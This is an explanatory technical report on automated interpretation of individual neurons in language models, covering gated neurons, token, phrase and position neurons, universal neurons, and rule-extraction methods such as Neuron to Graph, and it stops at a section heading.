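# Automated interpretation of language-model neurons and its blind spots

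## What a neuron is and how a machine comes to describe it

Automated neuron interpretation uses one language model to describe the individual units inside another. The first model reads text excerpts that produced a strong response in a single unit, then writes a short description of what the excerpts have in common, such as "years in the nineteenth century" or "legal prose". A scoring procedure then checks the description against the unit's behaviour. The technique is part of interpretability research, which tries to explain what a neural network does from what happens inside it.

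Researchers automate this work mainly because models have so many neurons. In 2023 OpenAI had its model GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of the much older GPT-2. Many studies now use Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small 2024 model from Meta. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) counts 86,016 neurons in six of its layers, which comes to 14,336 a layer and 458,752 over all 32. A person who spent five minutes on each would need about 38,000 hours, or nineteen years of full-time work, to label them all. Mixture-of-experts models, which keep many alternative blocks of neurons in each layer and use only a few at a time, have far more neurons.

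Neuron labels matter to people who want to oversee language models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) hope that tracing a computation through a model's neurons will expose reasoning steps that the model's written answer leaves out. Such a trace is only a list of neuron numbers until a person or a machine describes what each neuron responds to.

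### From text to activations

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of one. "Court" is usually a single token, while a rare surname may take three or four. The model then looks up a vector for each token, a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. Everything after that is arithmetic on those vectors.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers built to the same plan. Each token position has a running vector, known as the residual stream, which starts out as the looked-up vector for that token. Every layer adds to it twice. The attention block goes first: it takes information from the vectors at earlier positions and adds a weighted mixture of it to the current one. The feed-forward layer, or MLP (for "multilayer perceptron"), goes second and works on each position by itself. In the notation of Arora and colleagues, with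 r for the residual stream, a for the attention output and m for the MLP output, layer i computes

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

After the last layer the model turns the vector at each position into a probability for every token that might come next.

Attention runs before the MLP, which processes each position separately. If a neuron responds differently to "held" in a court report and "held" in a love letter, that is because attention has already mixed information about the earlier words into the vector at "held". Later words can't affect the response, since these models attend only backwards.

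### One neuron

In this report, a neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP. Older work used the word more loosely. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021), a survey from before language models were used to describe neurons, applies it to any single dimension of any component's output, including each of the 768 numbers that a layer of the model BERT produces.

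In its simplest form a neuron consists of two weight vectors, which training has fixed, and a nonlinear function σ between them. If x is the vector that reaches the MLP at some token, then, leaving out a constant,

activation = σ(w_in · x)

added to the residual stream = activation × w_out

The dot product w_in · x is large when x points in nearly the same direction as w_in, so the input vector w_in determines which patterns the neuron responds to. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output vector w_out determines how the response affects the rest of the computation. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) explain that a common way to read w_out is to compare it with the model's vector for every token in its vocabulary. The neuron makes the tokens with the highest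 values more likely and those with the lowest values less likely. A description of when a neuron fires covers only the input side, so two neurons could have the same description but push the model towards quite different next words.

The same weights apply at every position, so a neuron produces one number, its activation, for each token. The neuron "fires" at a token when its activation is well away from its resting value, which is zero for ReLU. A text of a thousand tokens gives a thousand activations per neuron, or about 459 million across all the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B.

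The usual reason for studying neurons rather than arbitrary directions in the network is that the nonlinearity acts on each neuron's number separately. This gives the neuron axes a special role that arbitrary directions lack. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that preserves Llama's choice between singular and plural verbs. The sets they found among neuron activations were about a hundred times smaller than those among the MLP's outputs, which combine the contributions of all the neurons. They hypothesize that the special role of the neuron axes explains the difference.

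Most recent models use a gated neuron, which has a second input vector. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe the SwiGLU version, found in the Llama and OLMo families (Google's Gemma has a close relative):

activation = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. It returns roughly its input when the input is large and positive, roughly zero when the input is large and negative, and dips slightly below zero in between. If w_gate · x is 4 and w_in · x is 3, the activation is about 11.8. If w_in · x is −3 instead, the activation is about −11.8, and the neuron subtracts its output vector from the residual stream instead of adding it. If w_gate · x is −4 and w_in · x is 3, the gate is almost closed and the activation is only about −0.2.

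A gated neuron has a positive and a negative pole, and each can respond to its own kind of text. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) explain why in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. When the activation is strong, the formula is close to a product of the two dot products, which is selective for the sum of the two input vectors at the positive pole and for their difference at the negative pole. They report that these two directions are roughly perpendicular, so they treat every neuron as two units.

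The negative pole is as important as the positive one. Gerstner and Schütze point out that flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves the network's behavior unchanged, because the activation and the output vector both change sign and their product stays the same. Which pole counts as "positive" is therefore an accident of training, and a pipeline that collects only positive activations arbitrarily discards half of what the neuron does.

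### Two neurons on one sentence

The sentence and numbers below are invented. The upper row shows a token neuron, whose activation depends mainly on the current token, here "held". The lower row shows a topic neuron, which stays active across a passage because of the passage's subject, language or kind of text. In this example, the subject is law.

| | Then | the | court | held | that | the | tenant | held | the | keys |
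|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token neuron ("held") | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Topic neuron (law) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.7 |

The token neuron has nearly the same activation for "held" when it means the court ruled as when it means the tenant had something, and its activation is flat on all other words. The topic neuron is barely active until "court" appears, then stays active even on words with little meaning of their own, such as "that" and "the", because attention keeps carrying the legal context forward.

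The token "the" occurs three times. A table listing each token's average activation would reproduce the token neuron's row almost exactly. For the topic neuron, it would put 2.5 under each "the", but the true values are 0.2, 3.5 and 3.8. Only the words before "the" differ between the three cases.

### Polysemantic neurons, superposition and SAE features

Real neurons are often less tidy than either of these. A polysemantic neuron fires on several kinds of text that seem unrelated. The standard example comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study at the AI company Anthropic of a very small language model with one layer and 512 neurons. One of those neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that web browsers send to servers) and Korean text. Researchers disagree about how common such neurons are in large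 models.

Superposition is a hypothesis about why some neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. It holds that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This can work because most concepts are absent from most text. If Korean and HTTP requests almost never appear together, the two can share neurons without much confusion, and the pattern across many neurons still shows which is present.

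Superposition need not be the only reason a neuron responds to unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model can predict that token with certainty but must split its probability evenly among three tokens in the other situations, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two of the four, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training reduces loss, so it favours the neuron with two unrelated triggers, even though nothing is in superposition.

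A sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature is an alternative unit, meant to be cleaner than a neuron. The autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is a feature, and its activation on an input x is one entry of ReLU(W(x − b) + c), where training sets the matrix W and the constants b and c. In the run that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, the autoencoder broke down the activations of 512 neurons into 4,096 features.

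Many researchers accepted that neurons were the wrong unit and moved to features like these, and much of the work on scoring shifted to features too. For example, EleutherAI, an open-source research group, tested several scoring methods on descriptions of SAE features. These methods also work for neurons, because a scorer needs only excerpts of text with a number at each token, and the procedure is the same whether the number came from a neuron or an SAE feature.

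An SAE feature is exactly zero on most tokens and never negative, so it is clear when the feature is active. A gated neuron has a small positive or negative activation on nearly every token, so somebody has to choose a sign and a cut-off before asking whether it is active. Shabalin and Piotrowski split each neuron by sign and keep roughly the 50 strongest activations in a layer. This choice is reasonable, but a description that fits a neuron's strongest activations may not fit the rest.

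Work from 2026 has renewed interest in neurons as units of analysis. Arora and colleagues reproduced Llama-3.1-8B's subject–verb agreement almost completely with only about 200 neurons, matching the performance of SAE features on that task. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons, across six layers of the same model, that make it follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. They kept those six on, along with four neurons that rank among the most influential in their layers on more than a fifth of prompts. When they switched off all the other neurons in the six layers, the model's predictions after "an" barely changed.

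### The three steps

People described neurons from examples well before language models could do it for them. Sajjad and colleagues recount a study from 2017 that pulled out the twenty five-word contexts with the strongest activations for each neuron, after which a person looked them over and named the concept. The automated pipeline keeps that basic plan and has three steps:

1. Run the model over a large body of text and collect the neuron's top-activating examples, the excerpts on which it fires most strongly.
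2. Show the examples to a language model, the explainer, which writes the description.
3. Score the description, usually by giving it to another language model, the scorer, which has to predict from the description alone where the neuron fires.

The explainer doesn't have to be a very large model. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of the model, written by an 8-billion-parameter explainer, the same size as the model it described. A polysemantic neuron causes trouble at the second step whatever the explainer's size because, as *NeuronScope* (2026) points out, a single description that has to cover several unrelated triggers becomes vague.

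The third step turns out differently for the two neurons in the table. A scorer told that a neuron fires on the word "held" can mark two tokens out of ten and be right about all ten. If it is told instead that the neuron fires on legal text, it can see that the sentence qualifies, but it can't tell from the description that "tenant" should get 4.4 and "that" 3.4, or that the first "the" should get almost nothing.

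## Neurons that fire on particular tokens and phrases

Researchers can find token neurons, like the "held" neuron in the table above, without an explainer or a scorer. They run the model over a large body of text, record which token was present each time a neuron fired, and count the different tokens. If a few tokens account for nearly all the firing, the neuron is a candidate. Researchers can find phrase neurons the same way by recording the last two or three tokens instead of one.

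*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) studies these neurons in OPT, Meta's family of open models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT dates from 2022 and is far behind current models, but its neurons use ReLU, so it is simple to count a neuron as firing whenever its activation is non-zero.

### Counting triggers

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, so "as a result" is a trigram if each word is one token. When a neuron fires at a token, Voita and colleagues treat the n-gram ending at that token as the trigger. They recorded triggers over 5 million tokens of Wikipedia, Reddit, Hacker News, mathematics problems and code, then counted how many different n-grams were needed to cover at least 95% of each neuron's firings.

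Suppose a neuron fires 1,000 times: 600 times on "title", 250 on "Title", 110 on "titles" and once each on forty other tokens. The first two tokens cover 85% of the firings and the third brings the total to 96%, so the neuron's count, the fewest tokens needed to cover 95% of its firings, is three. A neuron that fires twice on each of 500 tokens has a count of 475.

In the largest OPT models, a "substantial proportion" of the neurons that Voita and colleagues examined have a count of between one and five tokens. They plot this share for each layer but give no overall figure. Neurons in larger models generally have lower counts. The exception is the 350-million-parameter model, whose neurons don't show this pattern. It normalizes its vectors after the attention and MLP blocks, while the other OPT models do so before. However, most neurons in the early layers fire on a large number of n-grams,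 according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), which summarizes the same study.

These counts cover only the lower half of each model. Voita and colleagues focused on that half because they had found that many of its neurons never fired over 20 million tokens, including more than 70% of those in some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model. The upper half had hardly any of these "dead" neurons. Their explanation is that early layers handle shallow properties such as word identity, which are few enough for a large model to give some of them their own neurons, while the concepts in later layers far outnumber the neurons available. That is plausible, but a count restricted to the lower half can't rule out token neurons higher up.

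They also applied a stricter test, for what they call token detectors:

1. Take the neurons that only one to five tokens can trigger.
2. Of those tokens, keep the ones on which the neuron fires at least 95% of the time they appear.
3. Accept the neuron if the remaining tokens account for at least 95% of its firings.

The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 token detectors among its roughly 2.4 million neurons (64 layers of 36,864 each), or about one in 440. Most detectors respond to variants of one word. One fires on "school", "School", "schools" and "schooling", and another on "he", "him" and "himself", with or without capitals. Different layers mostly detect different words. No layer has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but the layers together cover over 10,000.

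For trigrams, Voita and colleagues loosened the first step to allow up to fifty trigrams per neuron. Larger models again had more specialized neurons, and the gap between small and large models was wider than for single tokens. The number of trigrams with a detector jumped at 30 billion parameters.

### Position neurons

Some OPT neurons respond to neither a token nor a topic. They fire according to how far into the text the current token is, whatever the words are. To find them, Voita and colleagues measured the mutual information between a neuron's firing and the token's position, that is, how much knowing the position helps to predict whether the neuron fires:

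I = (1/T) × Σ [ f(p) log( f(p)/f ) + (1 − f(p)) log( (1 − f(p))/(1 − f) ) ]

The sum runs over all T positions, here 2,048. The neuron fires at position p in a fraction f(p) of the texts, and f is its overall firing rate. A neuron that fires 10% of the time at every position scores zero. With natural logarithms, the maximum score is 0.69, which a neuron reaches if it always fires in the first half of a text and never in the second. The cut-off was 0.05, which excludes some neurons that clearly depend on position. For example, a neuron that always fires at the first four positions and never elsewhere scores only 0.014, because it rarely fires overall.

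The second layer of the 125-million-parameter OPT model has ten position neurons that switch on and off at regular intervals along the text. Their ranges are shifted copies of one another, and together they cover every position. The larger OPT models have no such neurons. Their position neurons follow broader patterns, such as never firing beyond a certain point. An explainer given a position neuron's top-activating excerpts without their positions has no shared word or subject to find.

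### Matching neurons across training runs

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) began with neurons that recur when the same architecture is trained several times on the same data from different random starting weights. Such neurons are less likely to be an accident of one training run. The study used five copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium that differed only in the random seed.

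For each neuron in one copy, they calculated the correlation between its activations and those of every neuron in another copy, over 100 million tokens, and kept the highest. With tens of thousands of candidates, some neuron will correlate fairly well by chance. They therefore repeated the search after mixing the activations in each layer of the other copy with a random matrix, so that no single number corresponded to a neuron, and subtracted the highest correlation in this second search from the highest in the first. A neuron counted as universal if this difference, averaged over the other four copies, was above 0.5.

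In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons passed, a little over 1%. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, another small model. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.5 cut-off is arbitrary. They don't know why the share is so much higher in GPT-2 small, and suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow.

The closest follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025), also studied GPT-2 small. It used the same correlation method at three points during training and found that the share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% to 5.71%. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. Switching off the universal neurons in the first layer disrupted the model's predictions far more than switching off those in any later layer, which fits the idea that early neurons do basic work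 on tokens. The paper also reports that switching off all the non-universal neurons changed the predictions very little, which is hard to believe without an independent check because those neurons make up about 94% of the total. The study didn't sort the neurons by what triggers them, so it supports the matching but provides no new evidence about how many are token neurons.

### Sorting neurons by reduction in variance

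Gurnee and colleagues next needed to find out what each universal neuron responds to. They wrote several hundred automatic yes-or-no tests for a token, such as whether it contains a digit, is in capitals or is a plural noun. For each neuron and test they calculated how much the variance of the activations falls once the answer is known:

reduction = 1 − [ (1 − β) × var(v | no) + β × var(v | yes) ] / var(v)

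Here v is the neuron's activations, β is the fraction of tokens for which the answer is yes, and var(v | yes) is the variance of v among those tokens. A value of 1 means the answer completely determines the activation, and 0 means it explains none of the variance.

The invented sentence from before, "Then the court held that the tenant held the keys", shows how this works. The token neuron's ten activations have a variance of 10.31. Take the test "is the current token 'held'?" The two "yes" tokens, 8.2 and 7.9, have a variance of 0.0225, and the other eight have a variance of about 0.0019. Weighting these by 0.2 and 0.8 gives 0.006, so the reduction is 1 − 0.006/10.31, or 0.999. The same calculation for the topic neuron, and for a second test, gives:

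| Test | Token neuron ("held") | Topic neuron (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the current token "held"? | 0.999 | 0.08 |
| Has "court" appeared yet? | 0.06 | 0.95 |

The measure can therefore identify either kind of neuron if someone has thought of the right test. Token tests are easy to generate because the vocabulary is a finite list. Topic tests are much harder to write, and Gurnee and colleagues expect that their tests left many interpretable neurons unclassified.

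This measure can also give a very different result from the coverage count. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a neuron might have an activation of 8.0 on each of ten occurrences of "held", 0.1 on 490 other tokens and zero on the rest. "Held" makes up only 2% of its firings, so the coverage count is high and the neuron looks unspecialized. But the reduction in variance for "held" is above 0.99, because variance depends on squared differences, and the weak activations contribute little to it. The better measure depends on whether the weak activations affect what the model does.

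### Unigram and alphabet neurons

The most common family of universal neurons was unigram neurons, which fire almost only when the current token is a particular word or piece of a word. They are mostly in the first two layers, and many have near-duplicates that respond to the same token. Gurnee and colleagues found that duplicates for the token "an" could respond differently to it as a word, at the start of "anagram" and in the middle of "gigantism". Very few of the duplicates had nearly identical weights, so they are probably not simple copies. They might compute independent estimates of the same thing, or each might also respond to a different, rarer pattern.

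Alphabet neurons are a subclass of the neurons that fire on particular tokens. Each fires most strongly on a single-letter token and more weakly on tokens that begin with that letter. Eighteen of the 26 English letters have at least one universal neuron of this kind.

Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that depend on the previous token, for example on whether it contains a comma. They identified these by rerunning the unigram tests with every label shifted one token later. Such neurons are most common in layers 4 to 6, later than the unigram neurons. This makes sense because attention has to bring over information about the previous token before an MLP neuron can use it. They also found position neurons like those in OPT, neurons for grammatical properties such as negation, and neurons that track topics.

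### Why a model would have them

One reason such neurons exist is that tokenizers split words. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces this explanation to a 2022 study at Anthropic, which found neurons that respond to "Libertarian" in a model whose tokenizer splits the word into "Libert" and "arian". The vector for "arian" alone doesn't distinguish libertarians from vegetarians. The model has to combine the pieces before later layers can use the word's meaning, a step researchers call detokenization.

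Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, worked out how Llama-2-7B combines the pieces of a split word. They artificially split words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, then compared the vector at the last piece with the vector for the intact word near the end of the network. Some splits worked much better than others. The model made nearly the same predictions for "ad" + "vanced" as for "advanced", but after "advance" + "d" it predicted endings such as "raft", as if "d" were the start of a new word.

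They then paired splits that worked with splits that failed but ended in the same token. For example, "po" + "or" gives a vector close to that of "poor", but "err" + "or" doesn't give one close to that of "error". In the second of the model's 32 layers, they copied the attention output at the last token from successful runs into failed ones, which moved the vector 53% of the way towards the successful word. For pairs with the same first piece and different last pieces, copying the attention output barely moved the vector, but copying the MLP output from the same layer again moved it 53% of the way. So attention brings over information about the earlier piece, and the MLP, where the neurons are, combines it with the current one.

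The same two stages appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested. In models that encode position by rotating vectors inside the attention block, such as the Llama family, the process was mostly complete within one to five layers. Models with a learned vector for each position needed five to ten layers. OPT uses learned vectors, so phrase neurons may be concentrated in fewer and earlier layers in Llama than in OPT. The experiments cover only words that exist as single tokens. They exclude the rare names and technical terms that tokenizers actually split, because these have no single-token version to compare against.

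Researchers disagree about whether a model looks up whole words in something like a dictionary. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) argues that MLP layers match a word's pieces to an "inner lexicon" that has more words in it than the tokenizer's vocabulary. Busigin and Pinter argue against a lookup, because the match improved smoothly as they scaled the MLP's output up from zero. But they scaled output that the neurons had already produced. A neuron that switches on abruptly for "Libert" + "arian" would also have a gradual effect if its output were scaled up gradually, so the result is weak evidence about how selective individual neurons are.

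The splitting of words into several tokens explains phrase neurons better than it explains neurons for whole common words such as "title". Gurnee and colleagues suggest that whole-word neurons exist because each token's embedding vector is too small to hold everything useful about the token, and early neurons add what is missing. Voita and colleagues found that token detectors also help remove the current token from the residual stream, which starts out as that token and has to end up as a prediction of the next one. For over 80% of the token detectors in OPT, the output vector points away from the tokens that trigger the neuron. One of the "school" neurons, for example, makes "girl", "boy" and "district" more likely and every form of "school" less likely.

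Some language models now have a separate component for recognizing phrases. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) introduces Engram, a table of stored vectors that the model looks up using only the last few tokens. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), a gate then scales the result to suit the context, and it tends to open for fixed phrases and names of several tokens. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram tables in two of its layers, and according to *NGM* (2026), Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a similar mechanism. Models like these might need fewer phrase neurons, but confirming this would require counting them.

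### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the coverage count on a current model. With gated neurons, a researcher would have to choose a cut-off and count the two poles separately. The variance measure needs no cut-off and would be easier to apply.

The available evidence is indirect. Arora and colleagues list machine-written descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, several of which refer to a single token, such as a colon in layer 1 and the fragment "pij" in layer 31, the last layer. Another neuron in layer 31 fires on a quotation mark that follows a comma. If the descriptions are right, token and phrase neurons also occur at the top of the network, where Voita and colleagues didn't count them. But these neurons are on the list because they affect particular predictions, so they can't show how common the type is.

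*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) also complicates the idea that phrases are detected in early layers. It examines groups of directions instead of single neurons. In GPT-2, the groups that respond to phrases are spread fairly evenly across the layers. In Mamba, a type of model that doesn't use attention, they are mostly in early layers in small models and middle layers in large ones.

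Neurons can also affect which phrases a model produces. Shilov and colleagues had a language model classify the behaviours that depend on small groups of neurons, and the largest class, at 42.3% of the groups, was completing common phrases such as "make up". This class is based on what the neurons cause the model to predict, so its neurons don't necessarily fire on a fixed phrase.

### Where counting goes wrong

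A neuron with a coverage count of one may still depend on context. Suppose a neuron fires 1,000 times and 970 of those firings are on "held", so that one token covers 97% of them. If "held" occurs 4,000 times in the corpus, the neuron doesn't fire on about three-quarters of those occurrences, and it may be firing only when the text is about a court. The coverage count can't reveal this because it is calculated only from the firings and omits the times the token appeared without the neuron firing.

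The second step of the token-detector test checks whether neurons fire reliably on their own tokens, and it probably eliminates most candidates. The lower half of OPT-66b has about 1.2 million neurons. If 70% of them are dead, around 350,000 remain, and the 5,351 detectors are 1.5% of those. Unless the "substantial proportion" of neurons with counts of one to five was also that small, most of these neurons don't fire reliably on their own tokens, so something else in the text must help determine when they fire.

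A neuron that passes the test could still be sensitive to context, because the test records only whether the neuron fires. An activation of 1 on "held" in a love letter and an activation of 8 on it in a court report would count as the same result.

A neuron can also have a low count because it rarely fires. One that fires only five times in the corpus can't have more than five triggers, whatever it responds to. Since neurons in the larger OPT models fire less often, this could explain some of the trend with size. The opposite error happens with the comma neuron in GPT-2. Almost any token can follow a comma, so the neuron would have a very high count for both single tokens and pairs, even though its rule is very simple.

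To tell whether context matters, researchers have to keep the token the same and change the words around it, or check how well a rule that uses only nearby tokens predicts the activations.

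## Tests of whether a neuron is matching a surface pattern

A pattern matcher is a neuron whose activation a short rule over nearby tokens can predict, with no reference to what the text means. Three results together would make a strong case that a neuron is a pattern matcher:

- The rule predicts where the neuron fires in text that played no part in writing the rule.
- Edits that break the pattern silence the neuron, even if the meaning survives.
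- Edits that keep the pattern but change the meaning leave the neuron firing.

Good predictions don't show whether a neuron is responding to a pattern or a meaning, because the two often occur together. For example, the words "once upon a time" and the start of a fairy tale rarely occur separately. Edits can separate them, but someone has to write the edits, so they cover few sentences and only the alternatives the writer thought of. No published study appears to have run all three tests on the neurons of a current model.

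### Turning examples into a rule

In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) describe a program that derives a rule for each neuron from its top-activating examples. They tried it on a small transformer with six layers of 3,072 neurons. Its activation function, SoLU, discourages many neurons in a layer from firing at once and so makes polysemantic neurons less common. For each neuron, they used ten excerpts of 1,024 tokens to build the rule and another ten to test it.

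The program has four steps. The numbers are for an invented neuron that activates at 8.0 on "not" in "If the seal breaks, do not open the box".

1. **Prune.** Find the token with the highest activation, called the pivot. Start from the pivot alone and add the preceding tokens one by one until the activation is at least half its original value. "Not" alone gives 1.2 and "do not" gives 7.5, so the program keeps "do not" and discards the rest.
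2. **Measure importance.** Replace each remaining token in turn with a meaningless padding token. Its importance is 1 − (activation with the token replaced) / (activation with it present). Without "do" the activation falls to 1.5, so the importance of "do" is 1 − 1.5/7.5, or 0.8.
3. **Substitute.** Ask DistilBERT, a small model that fills in missing words, for alternatives to the important tokens before the pivot. Keep those that leave the pivot with more than half its activation. "Does" gives 6.9 and "did" gives 6.2, so both stay. "Could" gives 1.1 and goes.
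4. **Merge.** Combine the surviving sequences into a graph that runs backwards from the pivot. Unimportant positions become wildcards that match any token. Each complete path stores an activation, as a fraction of the neuron's maximum.

(The paper prints the fraction in step 2 upside down, which contradicts its own explanation of what the number means.)

The finished graph for the invented neuron amounts to the rule "fires on 'not' straight after 'do', 'does' or 'did'". On new text, the program checks each token and the words before it against the graph, then predicts the stored activation if a path matches and zero if none does. One real neuron in the SoLU model has a graph almost as simple. That neuron fires on "except" after certain words, including "everyone".

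Steps 1 and 2 are edits that break the pattern, so the method covers part of the second test as well as the first. It does not include the third, because DistilBERT's substitutes show which other words keep the neuron firing, whether or not they preserve the meaning.

### Comparison with lookup tables

Foote and colleagues counted a neuron as firing when its activation was above half its maximum. They then compared the predicted firings with the real ones using two standard measures:

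precision = correct predictions of firing / all predictions of firing

recall = correct predictions of firing / all real firings

A rule that predicts firing too often has low precision, and one that misses firings has low recall. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low.

They also tested two cruder predictors. The token-lookup baseline here gives each token its highest activation in the ten training excerpts. The 5-token lookup predicts firing only if the five preceding tokens also match. The table gives precision, then recall, averaged over the neurons in each layer.

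| Layer | Neuron to Graph | Token lookup | 5-token lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 / 0.84 | 0.45 / 0.89 | 0.97 / 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.64 / 0.82 | 0.36 / 0.90 | 0.96 / 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 0.29 / 0.85 | 0.93 / 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.45 / 0.71 | 0.23 / 0.82 | 0.91 / 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.39 / 0.66 | 0.22 / 0.78 | 0.89 / 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.38 / 0.68 | 0.20 / 0.81 | 0.86 / 0.26 |

The graphs have the best average F1 score in every layer, but their score falls from 0.68 in layer 0 to 0.37 in layer 5, while token lookup's falls from 0.53 to 0.27. In layer 0, taking the preceding words into account raises precision from 0.45 to 0.67 and lowers recall slightly, so many of these early neurons depend on more than the current token. Even there, about a third of the graphs' predictions are wrong on average.

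According to Foote and colleagues, recall falls in later layers because neurons there tend to respond to abstract concepts that many different tokens can express. Ten excerpts contain only some of those tokens. The token lookup's recall also falls, by eight points, which supports this explanation. The lookup ignores context, so it can miss a firing only if the neuron never fired strongly on that token in the training excerpts.

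The graphs lose twice as much recall, probably because they keep less of each excerpt. According to the paper, each excerpt contributes one pivot, and DistilBERT replaces only the words before it. A graph built from ten excerpts can therefore predict firing on at most ten different tokens, and only when the right words come before them. Neurons in later layers also depend on longer stretches of text. When Foote and colleagues removed the preceding context token by token, activations changed more gradually in those layers.

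Recall for the 5-token lookup instead rises from 0.13 to 0.26. Foote and colleagues interpret this as evidence that later neurons need longer and more specific context. The rise could also come from more boilerplate in the top examples of later neurons, since an exact match requires the test excerpts to repeat strings from the training excerpts.

These scores probably overstate how well the rules predict the neuron's firing. The test excerpts come from the same top 20 as the training excerpts, so the neuron fires strongly somewhere in each one. In ordinary text, a rule has many more chances to predict a firing that doesn't happen.

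A low score doesn't show that a neuron responds to meaning. While searching the graphs, Foote and colleagues found a neuron that seems to fire on almost any kind of token when it belongs to a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. This rule is short and doesn't refer to meaning, but a graph made of particular tokens can only list instances of it.

### Pattern rules for SAE features

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used a simplified version of the method on SAE features in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They wanted to know whether a feature has an explanation that is both necessary and sufficient for it to fire. Their example is a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word 'stop'" covers every firing, but it also covers all the other uses of "stop". It still gets a high score under OpenAI's earlier method,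 in which GPT-4 predicts activations, because that score depends mostly on recall.

To detect this error, a researcher has to measure how often the description predicts a firing that doesn't happen. Features fire rarely, so this takes a lot of text, and running GPT-4 over all of it was too expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used token rules, which are less expressive but take almost no compute to run, so that they could measure precision.

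One version of the test finds the shortest run of tokens that still activates the feature at half strength or more, then replaces the token at each position with padding to see where the rule can use a wildcard. It also checks whether the rule depends on position in the text. It builds each rule from up to 16 random activations, a fairer sample than the 20 strongest, and measures recall on another 16. The results varied widely. One feature's rule had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another's had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

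Token rules fitted best when the autoencoder had many features and used few at a time. Allowing more active features made the rules fit worse, but up to a point it also improved the match between individual features and a set of 61 known distinctions, such as sentiment or the language of a text. So the autoencoders that token rules fit best don't necessarily have the most meaningful features. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method captures only very simple patterns.

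Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) later used more expressive rules in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They described SAE features of the attention output in GPT-2 small with skip-grams, which match two items with any amount of text between them, such as "If … then". They ranked candidate rules using the model's weights and tested them on strongly activating text and on random text where the feature was off. Most features needed around 100 skip-grams for a good description, and the fit was again worse in higher layers.

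Friedman and colleagues also looked for absence rules, in which a word prevents a feature from firing. For example, "speaks" after the name of a Canadian city might activate a feature that promotes "English", except when the city is Montreal. A program that learns only from text where the feature fired gets no examples with Montreal, so it can't learn the exception. They estimate in one passage that over a quarter of features have such exceptions, and in another that a majority do. The exceptions occur even in the first layer. Missed exceptions may also explain some of Neuron to Graph's wrong predictions.

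Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, went further by letting rules refer to meaning. A language model describes each feature using a small set of operators for exact strings, forms of one word, members of a category such as colours, and a context such as politics. These descriptions scored about as well as ordinary English ones for SAE features in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. Many features in early layers needed only one operator, while descriptions of features in later layers needed more parts and used more categories.

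The same study accidentally produced an example of the third result. One GPT-2 feature fires on forms of "expected to", and its English description included the claim that the phrase indicates anticipation. A participant asked to invent a sentence that would not activate the feature wrote that someone didn't know what the phrase "expected to" meant. The feature fired strongly, even though nobody in the sentence anticipates anything.

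### Human labels and deleted words

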